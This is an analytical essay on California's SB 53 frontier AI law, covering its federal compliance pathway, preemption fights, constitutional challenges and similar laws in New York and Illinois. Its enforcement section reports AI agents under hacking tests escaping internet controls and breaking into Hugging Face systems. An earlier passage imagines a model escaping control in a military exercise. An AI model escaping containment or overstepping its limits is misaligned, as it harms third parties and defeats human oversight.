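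Section 22757.15 imposes civil penalties only on large frontier developers. One ground for a penalty is failing to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13". The federal pathway is part of that section, so the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer that missed the federal deadline. The developer might reply that it still met California's 15-day deadline, but this defense is weak because the developer chose to replace that deadline with the federal one.

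The position is less clear if a large developer reports on time but breaks another part of the federal regulation, such as a requirement to keep records of the incident for a year. The statute makes any failure to meet the designated standard a violation. The penalty section, however, covers only four kinds of failure:

- not publishing or sending a required document
- making a prohibited false statement
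- not reporting an incident as required
- not following the company's own framework

Poor record-keeping doesn't fit any of these well, so the Attorney General might be able to prove a violation but not obtain a penalty for it.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promised in its framework to meet the federal reporting deadline, a late report would also breach the framework, and the Attorney General could argue for a second penalty.

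A smaller frontier developer that missed the federal deadline would also violate SB 53, but would face no penalty under section 22757.15. The whistleblower provisions would still protect a safety employee from retaliation for telling the Attorney General about the late report, because they cover reports of any violation of the law's frontier AI chapter.

A developer might also try to avoid the problem by withdrawing from the pathway on the fourth day, before the federal deadline passed, and relying on California's 15 days. The statute requires it only to tell OES and sets no notice period. Switching back would break no rule if OES had designated voluntary guidance, but if the federal regulation were binding, the developer would still have a report due to the federal agency on the fifth day. OES might try to prevent this by requiring advance notice in the regulation that designates the guidance,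 though the statute doesn't expressly give it that power.

### A federal rule that sends California no reports

OES can designate a federal rule even if California would receive none of the reports, because the statute provides that the federal document "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of California".

California might then not learn about some incidents at the developers it regulates. The annual summaries that OES must produce from January 2027 cover only incidents it has reviewed, so they would omit any incident that a developer had reported only to a federal agency. If a summary listed no incidents, readers couldn't tell whether none had occurred or whether developers had reported them elsewhere.

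SB 53 lets OES and the Attorney General send incident reports to the federal government, but it can't require federal agencies to share their own reports in return. OES could ask for a sharing agreement before designating a federal rule. The statute doesn't require such an agreement, but OES can refuse to designate the rule without one.

California would keep the power to penalize large developers that broke the federal rule. This could be valuable if the federal agency were reluctant to enforce the rule. But the Attorney General would first have to find out about the incident from the agency, an employee, a member of the public or the press.

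Weak federal enforcement probably wouldn't oblige OES to revoke the designation, because the conditions concern the federal document's requirements and purpose, not whether anyone enforces it. If an agency kept a strict reporting rule but ignored late reports, the rule would still meet California's conditions.

Routing all reports through one federal agency has a security benefit because fewer officials would hold sensitive details. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain what developers sent to OES. But they were objecting to the regular summaries of internal-use risks, which developers would still have to submit under the pathway.

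### Outside standards in a developer's own documents

Section 22757.12(a)(1) requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It names no particular standard and doesn't require developers to adopt any. A company could probably comply by explaining why it follows no international standard.

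The clause has more effect if a large developer's framework promises to follow a standard, because the developer must comply with its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to carry out every commitment in the safety chapter of the EU Code, then released a model without the risk assessment the Code calls for, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty. The European commitment would add to the developer's duties under SB 53, whereas OpenAI had wanted it to replace them. The risk of a penalty gives cautious companies a reason to write that they "take account of" the Code instead of promising to follow it.

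SB 53 reduces duplicate paperwork in another way, by letting a developer use its model card as its transparency report. The developer could then prepare one document for several governments, as long as it published everything California requires. A report sent privately to the European AI Office would not be enough.

Developers may also remove information from their published documents when necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law. For example, if federal scientists found a dangerous capability in a classified test, the developer would not have to publish the details. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no express right to request that version. SB 1047 would have given that right, according to the Assembly committee.

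### Yearly advice on who the law covers

The California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under section 22757.14, it has to consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal laws, regulations and guidance. If a federal law or regulation contains its own definition, the department must align its advice with that definition, as long as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

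Federal definitions have more weight than European ones. The department has to consider the EU's lower computing threshold but can reject it. If Congress chose a threshold of 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend the same number unless it conflicted with SB 53's purposes. It might well conflict, since a threshold ten times the current one could release some frontier developers from the law. A much lower federal threshold could also conflict, because the Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

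This clause binds the California Department of Technology but not developers or the Legislature. If the department recommended a federal definition, California's existing thresholds would still apply until the Legislature passed another bill. The department took public comments on the three definitions until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

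### Lawful federal activity

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. California couldn't directly regulate federal agencies' operations anyway, but the exclusion also reduces what private developers have to do. If the military lawfully used a model in a cyberattack, the developer would not have to cover the danger from that operation in its framework, but it would still have to consider what criminals might do with the same model.

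The exclusion also limits whistleblower protection. SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic danger would not cover an employee who believed that a lawful military use could kill many people.

Some incidents in federal operations remain reportable because a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, whether or not it meets the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model escaped its operators' control during a lawful military exercise and someone died, the developer would still have to tell OES, unless its federal contract prevented it from doing so.

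### Conflicts with federal contracts

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a term in a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. This exemption is in section 5 of the act, which is legally binding although it is not part of any state code. A contract term would not usually override state law by itself, so the exemption gives developers more protection than they could otherwise have expected.

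If a defense contract forbade a developer to disclose any incident in a classified project, the developer could not both follow the contract and report to OES, so the state reporting duty would not apply to that project. A contract that only required the developer to tell the Defense Department first would not conflict with the state duty, because the developer could report to both within California's deadline. For the same reason, a CAISI agreement that gave federal scientists access to a model would not excuse a developer from publishing its framework.

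Read literally, the exemption could reach much further. A federal agency that opposed state regulation could add a term to its contracts barring developers from sending incident reports to any state. If a developer agreed, SB 53's reporting duty would no longer apply to it, and Congress would not have to pass anything. Unlike the pathway, the exemption doesn't require the federal government to offer an equivalent rule or OES to approve one. It also covers the whole act, so a contract could in principle bar a developer from publishing its framework.

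California would have some arguments against such a contract. The word "strictly" and the instruction to interpret the act liberally both suggest that legislators wanted a narrow exemption. A court might also doubt that the agency had the authority to include a term unrelated to what it was buying. But the wording doesn't require the contract term to serve any security purpose, a weakness legislators could have avoided by limiting the exemption to classified work.

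### Preemption, severability and local rules

Section 5 also provides that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This provision restates the Supremacy Clause. A valid federal law would override SB 53 even without the provision, and including it doesn't make preemption more likely.

The severability clause has more practical value. It provides that the rest of the act stays in force if a court holds one part invalid. If a judge struck down the incident-reporting duty, for example, developers would still have to publish their frameworks. Courts often try to save the valid parts of a law anyway, but the clause makes it harder to argue that legislators would have wanted all of SB 53 or none of it.

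Another provision makes SB 53's duties "cumulative" with duties under other laws, so a developer can't argue that complying with the EU AI Act implicitly satisfies SB 53. The developer would need a clause that expressly accepts the European rules, and SB 53 has none.

The bar on local rules directly changes the law, because without it a city could have tried to impose stricter safety duties on frontier developers. Many opponents of the moratorium feared this kind of ceiling from Congress, though California set duties of its own in place of the local rules it displaced. The bar is also narrow, since it does not affect ordinances from before 2025 or local rules on other uses of AI, such as a city's own use of facial recognition.

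### When legislators added the clauses

Legislators added most of these clauses late. The table compares the bill as Wiener amended it on 8 July 2025 with the 5 September text that Newsom signed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the earlier version in July.

| Clause | 8 July | 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Federal compliance pathway | No; reports go to the Attorney General | Yes; reports go to OES |
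| Outside standards in frameworks | No | Yes |
| Federal and international thresholds | Attorney General must consider them when making rules | Department of Technology must consider them and align its advice with federal definitions where consistent |
| Redactions for national security and federal law | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion of lawful federal activity | No | Yes |
| Bar on local rules | No | Yes |

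Between July and September, the clause on definitions became more deferential to federal law but lost its force. The July version would have let the Attorney General use regulations to change who the bill covered, after considering federal thresholds. The September version required the state to align with federal definitions where possible, but only in advice that the Legislature could ignore.

The clauses on federal contracts, preemption and severability are harder to date. They were in the September text, but the committee didn't list them among the changes made since July, so they may have been in the bill by then.

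Legislators probably added the federal pathway in one of two rounds of Assembly amendments, on 2 and 5 September. According to LegiScan, the bill's text did not change between 17 July and 2 September, and the committee's summary of its July amendments doesn't mention the pathway. The senate's floor analysis says the 5 September amendments created the duty to report to OES, on which the pathway depends. But it says the same of the duty to publish safety frameworks, an early version of which was already in the July text, so it can't show which round added the pathway.

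OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August, less than four weeks before the pathway appeared in print. The letter could have influenced it, but no public record connects the two. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies did not ask for a federal pathway in the parts of their September letter that the committee reprinted.

There is better evidence that Newsom's office took part in the negotiations. At a hearing on 11 September, Wiener said the bill's supporters had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before the final amendments, according to CalMatters. Adam Billen of Encode also said the last round came out of talks with the governor's administration and others. Newsom later singled out the pathway for praise in his signing message, so his office may have asked for it, but neither Wiener nor Billen mentioned it at the hearing.

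Wiener had little reason to resist the pathway, because he gave up nothing unless a federal agency produced a reporting standard as strong as California's. He told the committee that "in an ideal world, we would have one federal regulation to apply everywhere", but that he did not expect one soon.

Few people seem to have paid much attention to the pathway before the final votes. The Senate floor analysis left it out of its list of the bill's provisions, as did the official digest at the top of the enacted law. The Assembly committee, however, described it and suggested that it "may lay the framework for a national standard" on reporting AI incidents. SB 53 shows federal agencies the minimum that California would accept, though it can't create a national standard itself.

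## Whether SB 53 provoked federal action against state laws

Supporters hoped SB 53 would move Congress towards a federal safety law. It could also have provoked Washington into blocking state laws altogether. American Innovators Network's *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* argued that when states regulate a new technology first, "it often complicates and delays national solutions". The full provocation argument has three premises:

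1. SB 53 alarmed AI investors and the White House.
2. Because of that alarm, they sought preemption that they would not otherwise have sought, or pursued it harder.
3. The result protects the public less than if California had passed no law.

The third premise is hard to satisfy. If the federal government overrode only SB 53, Californians would be back where they were before the law. They would be worse off only if the federal reaction also overrode other state laws or stopped states from passing better ones later.

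### The order of events

SB 53 can't have started the push for preemption, which began before the bill contained much to alarm anyone. When a House committee approved the moratorium in May 2025, SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute.

SB 53's expansion in July could still have revived the campaign for federal preemption, which had just lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. But Andreessen Horowitz was preparing its next arguments before the California legislature's final vote on the bill. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published on 2 September, set out the firm's constitutional case against bills in California and New York.

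A broader version of the argument would treat SB 1047 as the original provocation and the moratorium as a delayed response, which fits the dates better. But if the provocation had already occurred in 2024, Newsom would have gained little by vetoing SB 53 in 2025.

### Reactions to the signing

Observers disagreed at the time about how the federal government would respond. The law firm Mintz (2025) was unsure whether SB 53 would reinvigorate efforts in Congress to put federal policy first. Times of San Diego (2025) thought the law would almost certainly attract federal scrutiny, for two reasons largely unrelated to what it required: Trump had already told his cabinet to look for state laws that might obstruct innovation, and he and Newsom were political enemies.

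Andreessen Horowitz objected to the law as a precedent. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the "biggest danger of SB 53" was that states would take the lead in governing a national market, Industry Insider — California reported. He mentioned recent talks with the House and Senate about a federal standard and added "More to come", according to Lima-Strong. Those talks had started before Newsom signed the bill.

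Other companies were much less alarmed. Meta, which had made the moratorium a top priority, called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, and OpenAI welcomed the law's federal compliance pathway.

The sharpest reaction from the White House came two weeks later, on 14 October, when David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder linked the attack to Anthropic's support for SB 53. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the criticism "perplexing". Harm to startups was an odd complaint to make about SB 53, which places most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Sacks had already supported the moratorium months earlier, so although his post shows that SB 53 irritated him, it doesn't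 show that the law changed his mind about preemption.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption next tried to put it in the defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. While they were trying, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked. It criticized SB 53, California's new disclosure law, as well as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That criticism is the best evidence that SB 53 had added to the White House's hostility toward state AI laws.

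Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, noted reports that the administration had stopped work on the order but might revive it if the effort in Congress failed. The defense-bill attempt failed in the first week of December, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), and Trump signed the order on 11 December. This sequence suggests that the order was mainly a substitute for legislation that Congress had twice failed to pass, so the White House would have had the same reason to issue it if Newsom had vetoed SB 53.

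The final order no longer singled out California. The text on the White House website names only Colorado's law, which Trump said might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating groups differently. The Markup's list of recent California laws that federal agencies might challenge included four on subjects such as pricing algorithms and training data, but not SB 53. The day after the signing, Sacks defended the order on television but was unsure about targeting California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). Newsom accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con" (California Governor's Office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025)).

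Trump's order does not name SB 53, but two of its provisions fit the law at least as well as they fit Colorado's. In one, Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. In the other, he asked the FCC chairman to consider a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

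### What the order produced

Under the order, the Commerce Department would list objectionable state laws and refer some of them to a new Justice Department litigation task force. The same list would determine which states lost broadband money and would start the FCC's deadline to act. Separately, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

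Most of this was late. The table gives the position as far as it was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Tool | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Justice Department created it in January |
| Commerce review of state laws | 11 March 2026 | Not announced by 24 April; no confirmed publication since |
| Broadband funding notice | 11 March 2026 | Not released by 29 September |
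| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July; comments closed on 31 July |
| FCC proceeding on disclosure | Within 90 days of the Commerce list | Clock starts only when Commerce publishes |
| Proposal for Congress | No deadline | White House released a framework on 20 March |

Sources conflict on whether Commerce has condemned SB 53. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* dates the publication of Commerce's review to 11 March and lists SB 53 among four "onerous" laws, alongside Colorado's act, New York's RAISE Act and a California law on training data. No government publication confirms this, and it is probably wrong. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had not completed or publicly announced the review. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* also dates the FTC's statement to 11 March, although the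 FTC was still seeking comments on a proposed version in July. Both documents were due on 11 March, so the wiki may have listed deadlines as publication dates.

Commerce may have finished the review after April, and SB 53 would be a natural candidate for the list. The effect of a listing would depend on what the Justice Department, the FCC or the broadband program did next, because a listing alone would not change anyone's duties under the law.

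The FTC's proposal poses little threat to SB 53. According to the FTC (2026), companies that secretly distort their models' outputs for ideological reasons may be deceiving consumers, and federal law implicitly preempts a state law that conflicts with the federal scheme. SB 53 doesn't tell developers what their models may output. Even for state laws that do, the preemption theory is doubtful. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the commission "cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced". Attorneys general from 21 jurisdictions, including California, joined a comment led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) on the proposal.

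The administration has also been slow to carry out its funding threat. The order covers broadband program money not meant for building networks, up to $21 billion nationally. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that Commerce had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for explaining how states could use this money. Senators from both parties were pressing for its release. The delay affects states with no AI laws as well as California, so it puts no particular pressure on California to stop enforcing SB 53.

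### The March 2026 framework

The White House framework of 20 March 2026 was the order's most direct route to preemption because it asked Congress to enact a national standard that would displace some state AI laws. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the framework would preserve state powers over matters such as child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. Frontier safety is not on that list, so SB 53 would be vulnerable under a law along these lines.

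But the framework was only four pages long, and Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It has no effect on SB 53 unless Congress acts. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it proposed some federal protections, particularly for children, along with preemption. Republicans who had opposed the moratorium wanted those protections, and the White House moved towards them more because of the Senate vote than because of anything in SB 53.

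### The Colorado case

By early December 2026, there was no known federal suit against SB 53. The Justice Department had intervened against one state AI law, Colorado's. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over that law on 9 April 2026, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department did not immediately respond to a question about whether the case was part of the process the order set up. In June, the Associated Press still saw no sign that the White House had acted on its threat to sue a state or withhold money (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). The Associated Press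 and Proskauer reports are compatible if one counts only cases that the government starts itself.

The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. SB 53 contains nothing like either provision, so a federal win on this argument would not have helped anyone challenge it.

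Colorado's attorney general soon agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, weeks before the original was due to take effect on 30 June (Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026)). Federal pressure may have contributed, but efforts to amend and delay the law were under way before xAI sued. Stateline noted that the legislature had repealed the provision at issue before the FTC criticized Colorado in July.

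If any state law provoked the administration into a response that left residents with less protection, it was Colorado's. That law could affect employers, lenders and hospitals, whereas SB 53 applies to a handful of developers. The risk of a federal reaction may therefore depend more on what a state law requires, and how closely it matches the administration's political complaints, than on whether a state legislates first.

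### The dormant Commerce Clause

Opponents can challenge SB 53 in court without waiting for Congress, for example under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. In his order, Trump invites the task force to use this argument, which is also central to Andreessen Horowitz's case.

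The leading recent decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. They argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. The Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule. By five votes to four, it also rejected their claim that the law's burdens on commerce clearly outweighed its benefits in California, though the five justices in the majority disagreed on why.

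The decision makes three possible claims against SB 53 difficult:

- **Discrimination.** SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based. Many of those it covers are Californian, so it is hard to present the law as protecting local companies from outside competition.
- **Excessive burden.** Perault and Ramaswamy argued that bills like California's impose costs far beyond the state that greatly outweigh the local benefits. But SB 53 mostly requires very large companies to write, publish and follow documents that several of them already produced. The benefits are uncertain, since nobody can measure how many catastrophes a safety framework prevents, but the costs are small for companies of this size.
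- **Control of other states.** This is the most promising of the three, though still weak. The American Innovators Network (2025) pointed out that the Court left open a challenge to laws that regulate conduct entirely outside a state and are neither meant to prevent harm inside it nor do so.

SB 53 is weak on the last point because its definition of a frontier developer does not require any connection with California. A company that trained a model elsewhere and never offered it to Californians could plausibly argue that the state had no authority to demand its safety framework. The state would reply that a catastrophe such as a biological attack would not stop at the border. The developers most likely to face enforcement all do business in California, so this defect might prevent the state from applying the law to an out-of-state company without threatening its other applications.

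Kevin Frazier, writing for Notice & Comment, argued that AI differs from pork because a farmer can build separate pens for pigs destined for California, but a developer can't afford to train one frontier model for California and another for everyone else. Any change that a state forces on training therefore affects the whole country. This is a good objection to a state law that dictates how companies train models. It has much less force against SB 53, which lets a company decide how to train its model but requires it to publish how it manages the risks.

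The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized lawmakers who claim extraordinary authority to protect the whole nation when Congress doesn't act. Cato is right that federal inaction gives California no additional power, but the state doesn't need any to protect its own residents, even through a law that has effects elsewhere. Officials make this harder to argue in court when they defend SB 53 as a national standard instead of speaking only of Californians.

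Some of the strongest evidence that these claims would struggle comes from their supporters. The International Center for Law & Economics urged the Justice Department to fight state laws with effects outside the state, but conceded that recent Supreme Court decisions had "significantly weakened" arguments based on the dormant Commerce Clause. It recommended concentrating on areas where federal statutes already displace state law, but no such statute exists for frontier AI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, litigants often challenge state internet laws for regulating beyond state borders, but the Supreme Court has not applied a test for extraterritorial regulation in decades.

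### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is the more serious threat to SB 53, since most of the law's duties require companies to say something. Courts readily accept laws that make a business disclose plain facts about its products, such as ingredients, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. They are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject, and SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty.

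The incident reports are the easiest to defend. A developer gives a state agency the date and a short description of an event, much as companies in other industries report accidents. Basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's languages and intended uses, are also close to ordinary product information. The whistleblower provisions regulate how employers treat staff and compel little speech beyond a notice of rights, and the ban on false statements compels none.

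Frameworks and risk assessments are more exposed to legal challenge. To write them, a company has to judge how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and what response would be adequate, and experts disagree about both. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a challenger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defined categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material.

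California would have a reasonable answer to both. The two laws made companies give opinions about lawful speech, and the court worried that the state was using the reports to influence what people could say online. SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also largely lets companies decide what to write, so a company could say in its framework that it considers catastrophic risk remote. A challenger would reply that the state still forces companies to discuss, in the state's terms, a danger they may think is imaginary. How a court would rule is uncertain, but a challenge to the published risk assessments looks considerably stronger than one based on interstate commerce.

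In its Colorado suit, xAI argued more broadly that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). This argument would matter most for laws that change what a model outputs. SB 53 would not directly restrict that expression, even if a court accepted the argument.

A successful speech claim would probably not end SB 53. If a court struck down the requirement to publish assessments, the law's severability clause would help California keep the incident reports and whistleblower protections. Someone would also have to bring the case. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues thought the federal intervention in Colorado could encourage companies to bring more challenges. But developers that already publish frameworks, or that publicly supported SB 53, have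 little to gain from suing over it.

### California's enforcement under federal pressure

Federal pressure could weaken SB 53 without a court ruling if it made California reluctant to enforce the law. The state's largest legal action against an AI developer so far offers some evidence on whether that has happened. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which about 700 of its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities, and they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Bonta accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

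The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance rules. A claim of unlawful practices can rest on a breach of another statute, so the complaint could still cite SB 53. Neither Xinhua's article nor Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that it does.

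Bonta had a financial reason to use SB 53 if it applied. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. He would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant under the Unfair Competition Law to match one maximum SB 53 penalty.

The most likely explanation is that SB 53 did not fit the facts well. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and the harm in this case was to computer systems and data. The law's ban on false statements looks more useful, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. However, SB 53 would require Bonta to connect a false statement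 to catastrophic risk or to the company's published framework, which is harder than proving that OpenAI misled people about safety in general. He may also not have the evidence yet, since Johnson reported that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

A cautious state might also have preferred general consumer law, because Trump's order targets laws written for AI. But fear of federal action explains little else that California did. The state sued one of the country's most prominent AI companies eleven months after the order, and Newsom had told agencies in September to study stricter safety rules.

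California was similarly unyielding about broadband. In early November, its utilities commission accepted $1.4 billion in federal money but told the Commerce Department in a letter that the grant terms were vague and did not override state law, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). Some campaigners had wanted California to refuse the money because they feared that accepting it would put the state's own regulations at risk. The Trump administration gave the letter little weight, so the two sides may still dispute what California agreed to. It is unclear whether the terms affect AI laws.

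None of this proves that California would enforce SB 53 against a company that the White House supports. A better test would be a case where a large developer clearly violated its own framework, because Bonta would have a strong claim under SB 53 and wouldn't need to rely on a more general law.

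## Whether SB 53 moved Congress and other states towards a national standard

Supporters of SB 53 predicted that other states would copy it, that companies would then ask for a single rule, and that Congress would write one based on California's. By early December 2026, New York and Illinois had followed California, and OpenAI was urging more states to do the same. Members of Congress had modeled several bills on SB 53, but none had passed.

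### New York's amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Wiener added publication duties to SB 53, so the original act was not based on California's final text. Technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of it with a version modeled on SB 53, but legislators resisted. They agreed to use California's law as a base and keep several stricter provisions. Hochul signed the act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, on condition that the legislature amend it in the new year.

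| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | With the agreed amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the amended act |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
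| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The revenue and casualty figures are the clearest signs of California's influence. California's legislators settled on both only in the final weeks before passing SB 53, and the same numbers then appeared in New York's amendments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had enacted a version the industry could accept, other states moved quickly towards it.

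SB 53 weakened New York's RAISE Act by giving Governor Hochul a ready-made alternative without the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. But without that alternative, she might have vetoed the bill, as Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in California, so it is hard to say whether SB 53 left New Yorkers with less protection.

The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It requires developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", while SB 53 requires them to describe only their "approach". Large developers will fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

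### Illinois adds audits

Illinois went further than California or New York. Shortly before June 2026, its legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, as New York's had from the RAISE Act. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign the bill soon, and by mid-July OpenAI counted Illinois among the states that had enacted such laws.

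In most other respects SB 315 resembles SB 53, but sources disagree about its deadline for incident reports. CSIS says 15 days, as in California, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says 72 hours, as in New York. The 72-hour figure is probably more reliable, because CSIS makes other mistakes about the state laws, such as dating the start of SB 53 a year too late.

SB 315 also requires auditors to report any failure to comply, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS warned that this might discourage the independent researchers who do much of the outside testing of AI models. An audit requirement achieves little if few qualified people will do the work. California's legislators had heard the same objection in 2025.

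A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor can meet the main requirements of all three states' frontier AI laws, because none of them forbids what another requires. It has to file more paperwork and follow the strictest rule on each point, but it doesn't need a different model for each state. If more states add requirements, the total burden will grow even if the laws never conflict.

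### What nine frameworks share

CSIS compared nine sets of rules or proposals. Six were state measures: SB 53, SB 1047, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments that 20 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal.

All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal also include measures to keep models secure, and all except the amended RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments protect whistleblowers.

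The frameworks differ much more in what they cover:

- **Models.** Most of the state measures start at 10^26 computing operations, while the EU's strictest duties start at 10^25. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the higher figure and about fifteen between the two.
- **Harms.** The state measures concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and, in the newer ones, loss of control. The EU adds dangers to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.
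- **Companies.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers. SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power.
- **Outside checks.** Illinois requires audits, as would Michigan's bill. SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

No state has enacted a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, which was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047. CSIS found that state bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they advance, and that the more modest ones become law.

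This agreement is weaker evidence of California's influence than it appears. The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and many people worked on more than one of the frameworks. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the expert report behind SB 53. CSIS concluded that the frameworks developed together rather than spreading from one government to the rest. California's particular contribution was the thresholds and limits in SB 53's final text.

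Agreement on publishing frameworks also doesn't mean the frameworks work. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which the top company score for risk management maturity was 34 percent.

### OpenAI's change of position

In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept a federal or European agreement in place of its own rules. It supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, then backed the laws in New York and Illinois, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In July 2026 the company presented this as a strategy called "reverse federalism".

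Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a federal law would be best, but that states could create a national standard in practice by passing "laws that mirror one another". Congress could then adopt that standard. He wanted each state law to require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. In his account, California supplied the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added the audits.

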